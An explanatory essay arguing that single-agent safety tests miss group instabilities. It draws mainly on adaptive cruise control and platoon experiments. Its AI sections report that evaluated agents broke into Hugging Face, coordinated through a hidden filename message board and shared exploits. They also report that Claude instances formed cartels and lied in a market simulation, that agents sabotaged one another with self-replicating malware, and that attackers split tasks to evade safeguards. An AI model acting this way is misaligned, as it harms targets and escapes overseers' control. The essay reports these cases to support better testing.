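# Why safety tests in mixed populations miss instabilities among many AI agents

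## What a test of one agent among humans can and cannot show

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking an action, observing the result and acting again. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, is an agent in this broad sense. So is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, when software lets it place orders, run code or send messages. Organisations already use LLM agents to process documents, answer customers and write working code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to deal increasingly with agents that other organisations run.

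Developers usually test an agent alone or in a mixed population, where it acts alongside humans or unlike systems. But many agents will end up in a homogeneous population, made up of copies of one agent or of agents that share an underlying model. Part of the reason is cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the expense of training one leading model over millions of instances. Good behaviour in a mixed population may not predict good behaviour in a homogeneous one.

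### The question as a function of the share

Suppose a share p of a group of N participants are copies or close relatives of the tested agent, and F(p) is the whole group's score on any measure where higher is better, such as the fraction of deliveries that arrive on time. A trial of one agent among N − 1 humans gives F(1/N), which for large N is very close to F(0), the score of a group with no agents. Deployment may bring the score close to F(1), the score of a group made up entirely of such agents.

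The trial gives some information about F(1). The difference between F(1/N) and F(0) is what one agent adds, and if every further agent added the same amount, N agents would add N times as much and the trial would be enough to predict F(1). Suppose instead that F(p) = 50 + 10p − 30p². In a group of 100, the first agent raises the score from 50 to 50.097. Multiplying that increase by 100 predicts a score of about 59.7 for a group made up only of agents, but the formula gives 30. The squared term represents the effects that agents have on one another. It lowers the score by 0.003 when there is one agent and by 30 when there are a hundred, and few trials could distinguish 0.003 from noise. The score rises until agents make up a sixth of the group, and it drops below 50 once they make up more than a third.

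Real groups need not follow such a curve, and F can also bend the other way. For example, a shared signalling code is useless to a lone user but very useful when everyone uses it, so a trial of one agent can underestimate its value. A test near p = 0 measures the height of the curve at that end and, if the measurement is very precise, its slope there. Estimating F(1) from these results requires assumptions about the rest of the curve.

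Most tests are narrower still, because they score the agent's own conduct, not the group's result. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* distinguishes individual properties, which an observer can see in one agent in isolation, from interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents.

### Share, number and similarity

The share of similar agents, their number, and how alike they are usually change together between test and deployment. A car park is a simple example in which we can consider each change separately.

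A parking app might send its users to a little-known car park with 50 spaces near a stadium. If 1,000 drivers come on a match day and only one has the app, that driver parks at once, and a tester would rate the app highly.

- Now change the share. If all 1,000 drivers have the app, 950 of them find the car park full.
- Change the number and hold the share at 4 per cent. On the ordinary day 40 app users arrive and all of them fit. At a cup final with 10,000 drivers, 400 arrive for the same 50 spaces.
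- Change the similarity and hold the share at 100 per cent of 1,000 drivers. If the app picks at random among 25 such car parks, about 40 drivers go to each, and nearly everyone finds a space.

The drivers in the last case all run the same program, but their choices differ because the program chooses at random. Similarity of design therefore matters only to the extent that it produces correlated behaviour, the tendency of similar agents to make the same choice, or the same mistake, in the same situation. Agents with different designs can also behave alike. For example, two apps from rival companies would fill the same car park if both relied on the same map.

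Replacing humans with agents in a group of fixed size raises both the number of agents and their share of the group. If the group already consists entirely of copies of one agent, adding more copies raises only the number. Results from one kind of experiment don't necessarily apply to the other, and it is often unclear from reports of "scaling up" a population which kind was run.

### When the result carries over

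A test of one agent predicts how many agents will behave if the agent barely affects the other participants, if the combined effect of several agents is the sum of their individual effects, and if their errors are independent. Each assumption is reasonable in some settings.

A single automated car in a city, or one small trader in a large market, barely changes how the others behave. That assumption fails when the agents react mainly to each other. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent that performs well after training in isolation may face quite different conditions once other learning agents are present. A trial can also mislead because humans often repair an agent's mistakes without anyone recording it. For example, a clerk queries an odd order, or a driver behind leaves a little more room. The agent then appears to have done well on its own, but as p rises there are fewer people to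 make these repairs.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents influenced one another during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI meant them to work separately. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they used filenames in a compromised software repository as a hidden message board, adopted exploits that other agents had posted there, and cited their peers' conduct in their written reasoning to justify continuing. The strength of this influence is uncertain. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these runs and used models with weakened refusals. The shared exploits are stronger evidence of influence than the agents' appeals to their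 peers' conduct, because the exploits let agents take steps they might not have managed alone.

The assumption that effects add up fails wherever there is a threshold, such as the fiftieth space in the car park, or a task that needs several contributions at once. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which models were used to write vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with its safeguards removed succeeded 43 per cent of the time when they worked on separate parts of the task. The same thing can happen with copies of one model. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, as Anderson recounts, a hacking group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to split the work into harmless-looking pieces and passed them to other instances of Claude. Safeguards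 that judged each piece separately missed the overall operation.

Whether the effects of individual agents simply add up depends on the task as much as on the agents. Sometimes they do. Anthropic compared coordinated and independent groups of agents searching for software vulnerabilities, and both found similar numbers for the same amount of text processed. Anderson's explanation is that a flaw confined to one stretch of code needs only one agent to look there, so the work is easy to divide. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed is important and one agent's finding can redirect another's search.

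A test of one agent cannot show whether errors are independent across many agents. Suppose a test finds that an agent fails 5 per cent of the time, and an operator deploys 100 copies. If they fail independently, about five are failing at any moment, and the chance that twenty or more fail together is below one in a million. If a single feature of their shared surroundings triggers every failure, all 100 fail together 5 per cent of the time. The average number of failures is five in both cases, and a test of one agent gives the same 5 per cent, but the risk to anyone who depends on most of the agents working is much greater when the failures are shared.

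Anderson suggests two ways such joint failure could happen among LLM agents. Bad ideas can spread from one agent to another, or many agents can read the same thing, such as a file in a shared code base, and go wrong at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the first and found it easy to contain at present, but Anderson thinks this is partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. Errors can also affect the same people even when no agent influences another. Hammond and colleagues give the example of several decision systems, each with only the minimum unavoidable unfairness. If the systems all disadvantage the same people, the unfairness adds up, whereas systems that coordinated their decisions could make it cancel out.

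### Instability and steady bad outcomes

Two different things can go wrong when F(1) turns out lower than a test suggested. One is instability, in which a small disturbance grows as it passes between participants or over time, instead of dying out. An agent's gain is the size of its reaction divided by the size of the disturbance it reacts to. In a chain of 50 participants, each reacting to the one before, a disturbance shrinks to about 8 per cent of its original size by the end if every gain is 0.95, but grows more than elevenfold if every gain is 1.05. Traffic engineers call the shrinking case string stability when the participants are cars in a line.

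A single overreacting agent is almost impossible to notice in such a chain. If an agent with a gain of 1.05 replaces one of the 50 damped participants, the disturbance still falls to 8.5 per cent of its original size, against 7.7 per cent without the agent, because the other 49 absorb what it adds. Anyone who judged the agent by the group's result would pass it, even though a chain made entirely of such agents would amplify every small shock.

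The other possibility is that a group settles into a bad state and stays there. The standard example is pricing programs that keep prices high. Such a group can be stable, since the other programs may bring a price back to its old level after a tester cuts it. The disturbance then dies out, as a stability test requires, but customers keep paying too much. A search for growing swings would miss this, just as measuring average prices or average cost could miss swings that cancel out over the measurement period. A tester therefore needs to measure both the level of F and the group's response to a disturbance.

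Experiments with LLM agents have produced something close to both a steady bad outcome and an instability. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses, instances of Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and refused refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left both out for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. A cartel is a bad outcome that can hold steady. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a code base had slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut one another down, and in some runs they escalated to self-replicating malware. This is much nearer to instability because a small initial difference grew into open sabotage,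 although nobody measured a gain.

### Testing practice in 2026

An AI system can work acceptably on its own and still contribute to harm in a group. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, and warned that minor safety problems, tolerable in one agent, could compound across many in ways that inspecting one agent would not reveal. Anthropic similarly warned in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that harmless quirks in individual agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

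The tests had changed little by August 2026, when Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviewed them. The only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found in system cards were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 tests measure useful skill, and Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration", which means directing other agents, alongside long-document work and scientific reasoning. An agent's skill at directing others does not show whether a population of agents without a director is safe.

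Most of a system card describes how one model responds to the inputs it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports how the model responds to difficult requests, to users who try to talk it out of its safeguards, and to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents. Some of the attackers are AI systems that adapt over several turns, so the tests do include other agents, but as opponents rather than copies of the model. The card also includes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, in which the new model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, similarly describes tests of agentic safety, meaning safety when the model acts rather than only answers, in coding and in operating a computer.

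These tests are useful because they can catch harmful behavior in a single agent. A model that gives dangerous help to one user will give it to many, which is bad regardless of how agents behave in groups. But developers can go wrong when they treat a clean result as evidence about a population of AI agents.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how easily group behaviour can be overlooked. The company built a new evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0 per cent for the new model. That is a large reduction in the individual tendency that probably started the trouble, and fewer agents looking for ways to cheat should mean fewer that find a message board. But the evaluation still measures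 individual conduct. Anderson grants that such tests might draw out the same misbehaviour from a single agent, but argues that they cannot show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

The newest cards have begun to cover interaction between agents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on unintended communication between agents that covers proactive searches and engagement with messages from external agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026 with a section that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, labels "The Anti-Swarm". Both sections appeared after Anderson's review, so its count is out of date. A laboratory can measure some interactive properties, such as an agent's readiness to answer a stranger's message, with one agent and a planted message. But to estimate F(1), it would have to run the copies together and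 score the group.

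## How a small overreaction grows along a line of cars

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues showed that ordinary drivers can produce a traffic jam on a clear track. They put 22 cars on a circular single-lane track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. According to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the study, traffic flowed freely at first, but then the effect of one driver changing speed travelled round the track and briefly stopped some cars.

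Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam because no accident or bottleneck causes it. It began with small differences in the distances between cars. Oneindia (2008) reported that a cluster of several cars then had to stop briefly. Cars at the front of the cluster drove away at up to 40 km/h while others joined the back, so the jam moved backwards round the circuit at roughly 20 km/h, about the speed of such jams on real roads.

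Each car had about 10.5 metres of track. If the cars were 3.9 metres long, like the ones in a later experiment by the same group, that left gaps of about 6.6 metres, which a car at 30 km/h covers in 0.8 seconds.

The later experiment showed that a small reduction in this spacing can lead to jams. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, had students drive between 10 and 40 cars of a single model around a 314-metre ring. Traffic stayed smooth with up to 25 cars, or 12.6 metres of track per car. Jams formed with 28 or more, or 11.2 metres per car and below, although at 28 and 30 cars traffic sometimes flowed freely. These results come mostly from the second of two days, because on the first day the drivers were so cautious that their speeds varied no more on a crowded track than on an uncrowded one.

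Although a ring is an artificial road, Stern, Gunter and Work explain in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability* that it stands in for endless traffic, since every car has one ahead and one behind. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an American repeat of the experiment with 21 cars on a 260-metre ring, where a wave was visible 93 seconds after the start.

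A jam can form without any driver making a serious mistake. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, fitted a driving model to the recorded paths of Sugiyama's cars. Each simulated driver balances travelling at a preferred speed against the risk of hitting the car ahead, looking about 1.3 seconds into the future. With small random errors and differences of about 5 per cent between drivers, the model also reproduced the pattern in the 314-metre experiment without further fitting.

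The ring experiments show that traffic can jam without a bottleneck, but not how often this happens on real roads. Some traffic engineers still believe that every real jam is caused by a bottleneck, and that a jam only looks spontaneous when nobody has searched far enough for one. A ring might also exaggerate the effect, because a wave that goes all the way round meets the same drivers again. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, avoided this by sending 25 cars down a straight suburban road in Hefei, China, with the first driver holding a constant speed. When the first car went at about 15 km/h, some cars near the back occasionally stopped completely.

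### A stable pair can belong to an unstable line

A car and the one it follows have local stability, also called plant stability, if the following car settles down after the car ahead changes speed. A platoon, which is a line of vehicles each following the one ahead, has string stability if a disturbance shrinks as it passes along the line. A car can settle down and still brake a little harder than the car ahead did. If every car does this, each pair is stable but the platoon is not.

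The two properties have different thresholds even in a very simple model of driving. Suppose that a driver accelerates in proportion to the difference between the speed of the car ahead and their own, after a reaction time T, and let λ be the strength of that reaction. A large λT means that the driver reacts strongly to old information. Rothery, in *Car Following Models*, a chapter written for American highway engineers, gives the results:

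- If λT is below 1/e, about 0.37, the following car adjusts smoothly.
- If λT is between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it swings back and forth but settles.
- A long line of such cars is string stable only if λT is below 0.5.

So when λT is between 0.5 and 1.57, the follower always settles in a test of two cars, but a long enough line amplifies slow disturbances. Rothery's example has nine cars, 12 metres apart, with λT at 0.8. The first car slows by 8 km/h over two seconds and then speeds up again. About 24 seconds after it starts braking, the gap between the seventh and eighth cars falls to zero.

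Human drivers seem to be close to the threshold. In *Traffic Dynamics*, Chandler, Herman and Montroll (1958) measured a reaction time of about 1.5 seconds and a λ of about 0.37 per second, which multiply to 0.56. They concluded that people drive "on the verge of instability". With those averages, the worst kind of wave grows by about 3 per cent at each car. No driver would notice this, but the wave doubles over 25 cars.

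### The gain of one car under cruise control

Adaptive cruise control reacts to the gap as well as to the difference in speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, represent it with a short formula:

acceleration = k1(gap − η − t_h·v) + k2(speed of the car ahead − v)

Here v is the car's speed and η is its target gap when stationary. The time gap t_h is the extra gap, in seconds of travel, that the car keeps when moving, so its target gap is η + t_h·v. The constant k1 sets how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap, and k2 sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. When the gap is on target and the speeds are equal, both brackets are zero and the car holds its speed.

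To find out whether a platoon of these cars is string stable, we need the gain of one car. The steps are as follows.

1. Measure everything as a departure from steady driving. Let w be the departure in the speed of the car ahead, u the departure in the follower's speed and s the departure in the gap. The constant η cancels, and what remains is: rate of change of u = k1(s − t_h·u) + k2(w − u). The gap changes at the rate w − u.

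2. Let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall in a regular wave with frequency ω, in radians per second, so that one full wave takes 2π/ω seconds. Because the formula only adds and multiplies by constants, the follower's speed varies at the same frequency, though with a different size and timing. For waves like this, taking a rate of change is the same as multiplying by iω, where i is the square root of −1. The gap is then s = (w − u)/(iω).

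3. Substitute this for s, multiply through by iω and collect the terms. The result is u[k1 − ω² + iω(k1·t_h + k2)] = w[k1 + iω·k2].

4. Divide the size of u by the size of w. This is the gain at frequency ω:

gain = √[ (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·t_h + k2)²ω²) ]

The platoon is string stable if this gain is at most 1 at every frequency. The requirement covers the worst case because real traffic contains disturbances of every kind. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) similarly defines string stability by the largest gain over all possible disturbances.

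For the gain to be at most 1, the top of the fraction must be no larger than the bottom. After we cancel what they share and divide by ω², the condition is 2·k1 ≤ ω² + k1²·t_h² + 2·k1·k2·t_h. The ω² on the right makes this easiest to satisfy for fast waves and hardest for very slow ones. If it holds as ω approaches zero, it holds everywhere. Setting ω to zero and dividing by k1 leaves the criterion:

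k1·t_h² + 2·k2·t_h ≥ 2

The stationary gap η doesn't appear in the condition for string stability, so adding a few fixed metres between cars makes no difference to it. A longer time gap or a stronger reaction does help, at least in a car that reacts instantly.

Real cars don't, because sensors take time to measure the gap and to filter out noise. In the full model of Gunter and colleagues, the car learns the gap and the other car's speed τ seconds late but knows its own speed immediately. If we repeat the steps with this delay, the top of the fraction stays the same, and the bottom becomes (k1·cos ωτ − ω²)² + ((k1·t_h + k2)ω − k1·sin ωτ)². The criterion becomes:

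k1·t_h(t_h − 2τ) + 2·k2(t_h − τ) ≥ 2

This condition is the same as before when there is no delay, but a delay makes it harder to satisfy, and stronger reactions no longer always help. If the time gap is shorter than the delay, both brackets are negative, so the left side is negative for every k1 and k2, and no choice of reactions can make the platoon string stable. *V2I-Based Platooning Design with Delay Awareness* (2020) quotes a stricter rule for one existing adaptive cruise control design, which needs a time gap of more than twice the delay.

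### A worked example

Gunter and colleagues estimated these constants for several cars on sale in 2018 by recording each one as it followed another car on the road. For Vehicle A, a full-size sedan, at its shortest following setting, they found k1 = 0.052, k2 = 0.338, a time gap of 0.819 seconds and a delay of 0.948 seconds.

Vehicle A is very stable as the follower in a pair. In this model, the follower is certain to settle if k1·t_h + k2 is greater than k1·τ. For Vehicle A, these values are 0.381 and 0.049, so the first is nearly eight times the second.

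It fails in a platoon of identical cars. Even if we ignore the delay, the criterion requires k1·t_h² + 2·k2·t_h to be at least 2, and the sum is only 0.035 + 0.554 = 0.59. With the delay, the left side of the stricter criterion is −0.13. Different values of k1 and k2 wouldn't fix the problem, because the time gap is shorter than the delay.

The criterion shows that some waves grow. To find which ones grow, and how fast, we need the gain at each frequency. This is one form of the car's response function, which describes how the car reacts across a range of inputs. The table gives the results for Vehicle A with its delay included.

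| Time for one full wave | Gain of one car | Gain of seven cars in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 15 seconds | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 20 seconds | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 35 seconds | 1.28 | 5.6 |
| 60 seconds | 1.17 | 3.1 |
| 120 seconds | 1.05 | 1.4 |

The gain peaks at 1.28 when ω is about 0.18 radians per second, which corresponds to a wave period of 35 seconds. Without the delay, the peak would be 1.13. Waves grow if their period is longer than about 19 seconds and shrink if it is shorter.

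The last column follows from the column before it because gains multiply. Each car's speed is the input to the car behind. If the first follower turns a wave of size 1 into one of size 1.28, the second turns that into 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.64. After seven cars the wave is 1.28⁷, or about 5.6, times its original size, and after fifteen it would be about 40 times.

Suppose the car ahead is driving at around 50 mph and its speed varies over a range of 6 mph, at the worst possible frequency. Vehicle A's speed then varies over a range of 7.7 mph. Its gap, normally about 26 metres, shortens and lengthens by about 5 metres, so it never comes near the other car. Its hardest braking is about 0.3 metres per second squared, a twentieth of the hardest braking that Shen and colleagues allow their simulated drivers. A tester who watched only this car would see it pass any ordinary test of collision risk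 or comfort. But the speed of the seventh such car in a row would vary over a range of about 34 mph, if the formula still held for variations that large.

The choice of test matters too. If the tester taps the lead car's brakes every ten seconds, Vehicle A smooths out about half of the variation and appears to calm traffic. It overreacts only to slow changes of speed, and so slightly that the tester could easily put the excess down to chance.

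A test of one car can still be useful, because in a platoon of identical cars, the gain of a single car at every frequency determines whether disturbances grow. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, likewise say that studying one pair of vehicles is sufficient if all the vehicles behave alike. But the test has to measure the gain, which the usual tests of safety and comfort don't do.

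### Where the multiplication stops

The calculation applies to small disturbances. A car can't go slower than zero, and many cruise-control systems switch off below a minimum speed, so a wave can't keep growing by 28 per cent per car for ever. A real dip in speed also mixes many frequencies. Its slow parts grow while its fast parts fade, so the dip as a whole grows by less than a pure 35-second wave would.

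The calculation has a more serious problem when applied to people. If gains multiply, the variation in speed should increase faster and faster towards the back of a line. Jiang and colleagues found that in their 25 cars it increased by a smaller amount at each successive car, or by a roughly equal amount when the lead car was slow. All four standard driving models they tried produced the accelerating increase instead.

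Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that human drivers don't aim for one gap at each speed. In one run, a driver's gap stayed near 15 metres for almost three minutes and then grew to more than 30, while the car's speed barely changed. When the researchers let the preferred gap vary randomly over time in their models, the simulated curve flattened like the real one. This suggests that drivers create new disturbances as well as passing on the ones they receive.

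Human drivers can therefore produce a growing disturbance without following the formula closely. The formula should describe cruise control better, because the driver sets a following distance and the program then applies the same rule every time.

### Time gaps and radio links

Setting t_h to zero in the formula describes a car programmed to stay a fixed distance behind the one ahead, say 20 metres. The left side of the criterion is then zero without a delay and negative with one, so it can never reach 2. Every platoon that uses a fixed gap and only this information is therefore string unstable, whatever the values of k1 and k2.

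Suppose a car slows by 6 mph, or 2.7 metres per second, and stays at the lower speed. The car behind slows by the same amount one second later, and by then it is 2.7 metres too close. To restore a fixed gap, it has to go slower than the car ahead for a while. The next car back has to respond to this larger drop in speed, so it makes a larger correction.

A time gap removes the need for a correction, because the car's target distance shrinks as it slows. With a time gap of one second, slowing by 2.7 metres per second shortens the target distance by 2.7 metres, which is exactly how much closer the car's late reaction has brought it. The car still needs a correction if its reaction delay is longer than its time gap. Vehicle A detects a change after 0.948 seconds but keeps a time gap of only 0.819 seconds, so it always ends up too close and has to slow down more than the car ahead did.

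Longer time gaps therefore help keep an overreaction from growing. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues simulated nine identical cars behind a leader, with k1 and k2 both at 0.5 and no delay. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the cars overshot when the leader braked and again when it accelerated. With 3.2 seconds, each car responded more smoothly than the one in front. By the criterion, the threshold for these cars is about 1.24 seconds.

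Longer time gaps use more road space. If Vehicle A kept its k1, k2 and delay, it would need a time gap of about 3.5 seconds to be string stable. At 50 mph, a lane of 5-metre cars can carry about 2,600 vehicles an hour at Vehicle A's present shortest setting, but only about 900 at 3.5 seconds. Few road authorities would accept that reduction, and other cars would probably move into the gaps.

Choosing a longer setting on the dashboard isn't enough either, because it may also weaken the car's reactions. At Vehicle A's longest setting, Gunter and colleagues estimate a time gap of 2.05 seconds but much weaker reactions, with k1 at 0.012 and k2 at 0.167. The largest gain falls from 1.28 to about 1.16, so waves still grow, but more slowly. Stronger reactions would help at this time gap, though Stern and colleagues note that the vehicle's physical limits may rule them out.

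Radio links between cars can let them keep short gaps. If a car transmits its speed or braking, the car behind doesn't have to wait for its own sensors to detect the change. Gunter and colleagues note that connected, automated cars can form platoons with very small gaps, although cars on the market in 2019 didn't have these connections. The design in *V2I-Based Platooning Design with Delay Awareness*, which links vehicles with roadside equipment, also allows shorter time gaps than ordinary adaptive cruise control.

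However, a radio message also takes time to arrive, and in that design the range of settings that keep the platoon string stable shrinks as the delay grows. *Joint Communication and Control for Wireless Autonomous Vehicular Platoon Systems* (2018) derives two limits on the delay of the link between consecutive vehicles, one for the stability of each vehicle and one for the stability of the platoon. The delay has to stay below both, so an engineer who checks only that each vehicle settles down could approve a link that is too slow for the platoon.

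## Commercial cruise control: tests of two cars against tests of eight

Gunter and colleagues studied seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, driving more than 1,200 miles with adaptive cruise control (ACC) switched on, to find out whether the systems then on sale would damp small disturbances or amplify them. Tests with two cars suggested that all seven models would amplify them. To check the calculation for one of the models, Vehicle A, they ran an eight-car test in which seven Vehicle A cars followed a leader in a line. The amplification was larger than the two-car tests had led them to expect.

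### Two cars and a fitted model

The models ranged from a compact hybrid hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each one followed the same lead car, whose driver changed speed by adjusting its cruise control, so every model met much the same disturbances. The lead car went through four routines:

- It alternated between 55 and 49 mph, and then between 55 and 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds.
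- It climbed from 35 to 55 mph in steps of 5 mph and came back down, holding each speed for a minute.
- It did the same between 65 and 75 mph.
- It dropped from 55 mph by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph, stayed there for five seconds and sped up again.

These routines record how a car responds to changes of speed, which is the input to the stability calculation. In an earlier study of a single electric car, Gunter and colleagues explained that they need the calculation because it takes at least three cars to observe a disturbance in the gaps growing from one car to the next. With two, a researcher has to fit a model to the follower's behaviour and work out what a line of such followers would do.

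For each of the seven models, the researchers found the reaction strengths, time gap, delay and standing gap that brought a simulated follower's speed closest to the real follower's. They fitted these values to half of the 6 mph oscillations and tested them on the other recordings. For Vehicle A at its shortest following setting, the speed error was about 0.09 metres per second on the fitted data, at most about 0.2 on the remaining oscillations and the steps, and 0.36 on the sudden dips.

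The researchers then tested each fitted model for string stability at its shortest and longest following settings. All fourteen combinations failed, some much worse than others. In simulated lines of identical cars, they stopped a run when a car fell below its minimum ACC speed or a gap closed to zero. Vehicle F at its shortest setting reached that point in lines of more than four vehicles, while Vehicle C, the hybrid, did not reach it in lines of 15. The simulated cars lacked the emergency braking that real cars have, so a closed gap doesn't mean that real cars would crash.

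### Seven copies behind a leader

For the platoon test, the researchers used a computer-controlled leader, which could brake more precisely than a human driver. Seven identical Vehicle As followed it at 50 mph on their shortest following setting. The leader quickly slowed by 6 mph, to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the car in front. The seventh slowed by about 25 mph and dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which Vehicle A's cruise control works, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over.

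Gunter and colleagues also fed the leader's recorded speed into seven copies of the fitted model, so we can compare the prediction directly with the outcome.

| | Lowest speed of the last car | Growth of the 6 mph slowdown | Average growth per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation fitted to two-car tests | just under 15 m/s (about 33 mph) | about 2.8 times | about 16% |
| Eight real cars | below 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | at least 4.2 times | at least 23% |

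The two-car tests correctly showed amplification but understated it. In the simulation, the last car's cruise control would have stayed on. A gain of 1.23 per car is only about 6 per cent higher than one of 1.16. An engineer might well accept an error of that size in a model of one car, but over seven cars it compounds to about 50 per cent.

The researchers conclude only that their fitted models may underestimate the instability. A likely reason is that they fitted the models to speed changes of 6 mph, whereas the cars at the back of the platoon faced much larger and sharper ones. The models were already least accurate on sudden dips in speed. In *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, Shi and Li (2021) similarly found that a simple formula described the ACC of two Lincoln MKZs well only for gentle accelerations, up to about 0.5 metres per second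 squared. They think other parts of the control program, such as emergency braking, take over beyond that.

Shi and Li expected errors in the opposite direction, because earlier work had found that such simple formulas tend to exaggerate swings in speed. A prediction from two cars therefore can't safely be treated as either an upper or a lower limit. Gunter and colleagues also report only one platoon, of one car model at one setting, so the shortfall might be larger or smaller for other cars.

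### What a two-car test has to measure

The calculation for Vehicle A showed that a two-car test can predict a platoon's behavior only if it measures the follower's response function, not just whether the follower kept a safe distance.

*Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* (Milanés and Shladover, 2014) reports tests of four identical Infiniti M56s with factory-fitted adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the two-car test, the leader repeatedly sped up from 57 to 66 mph and slowed down again, a little more sharply each time. The follower's time gap mostly stayed within 0.1 seconds of its target. Milanés and Shladover describe this as good performance and add that a driver would probably feel that the car was locked on to the one ahead.

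However, the follower went slightly too fast each time the leader accelerated, and overshot more when the leader accelerated harder. When Milanés and Shladover drove the cars in a string, the ACC amplified the changes in speed. A tester who scored the two-car drive on gap-keeping or comfort would have passed the car, but comparing the size of the follower's speed changes with the leader's would have given a warning.

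Shi and Li used two-car data to make a prediction about a longer line. From 80 tests with one Lincoln following another, they calculated which frequency of speeding up and slowing down the cars would amplify most at each of their four following settings. They then put both Lincolns behind an Audi that alternated between 50 and 55 mph, with a full cycle lasting 18, 20, 22, 24 or 26 seconds.

| Following setting | Worst cycle predicted from two cars | Worst cycle observed with three cars | Average growth by the third car |
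|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 20.0 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.47 times |
| 2 | 20.6 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.42 times |
| 3 | 22.0 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.31 times |
| 4 (longest) | 25.4 seconds | 26 seconds | 1.18 times |

The match is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and Li tried only five cycle lengths, and the swings often grew by nearly the same amount from one to the next. At the longest setting, for example, they grew by a factor of 1.208 with a 26-second cycle and 1.201 with a 22-second one, so the match in that row could easily be luck. The steady fall in the last column is more convincing, and agrees with the theory that a longer time gap weakens the amplification.

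A platoon test can also miss an instability if the tester chooses the wrong disturbance. In their earlier study, Gunter and colleagues found that the electric car's ACC was string unstable, yet in simulation it reduced some disturbances in platoons of up to 15 cars. Vehicle A also damps fast waves, so the eight-car platoon might have looked very stable if its leader had produced only those. The response function covers the untested waves too, but the fitted formula leaves out behavior that the platoon test reveals, such as a system switching itself off at 25 mph.

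### Lines of different makes

Seven copies of one sedan rarely line up on the road by chance. A line of different makes, all using ACC, becomes more likely as the technology spreads. The line is only loosely a homogeneous population, because rival companies wrote the programs, but disturbances will still grow if most of the programs have a gain above 1.

Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, tested a platoon of seven cars made by Tesla, Audi, Mercedes and BMW in June 2018. Level 2 means that the car controls its own speed and steering while a driver supervises. The cars drove 465 km, mostly on Dutch motorways, with cruise control set to the shortest following distance and a professional driving instructor in each car. In one episode, the leader slowed from 100 to about 70 km/h and the last car slowed to about 40. In another, a vehicle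 ahead of the platoon slowed to 80 km/h on entering a tunnel, and the last car dropped below 40 in otherwise free-flowing traffic, which the driver behind it wasn't expecting.

The most dangerous moments came when the leader slowed, sped up and slowed again. Cars towards the back were still accelerating to catch up after those in front had begun to brake, and some drivers stepped in because the system hadn't reacted in time. Knoop and colleagues concluded that platoons of more than three or four such cars were undesirable, although as a comfort feature ACC "works well for individual drivers". Here they come close to stating the difference between the two kinds of test. Their evidence is rougher than that of Gunter and colleagues, because other drivers kept cutting into the platoon, about a quarter of the data was missing, and the stability analysis relies mostly on reading speed graphs.

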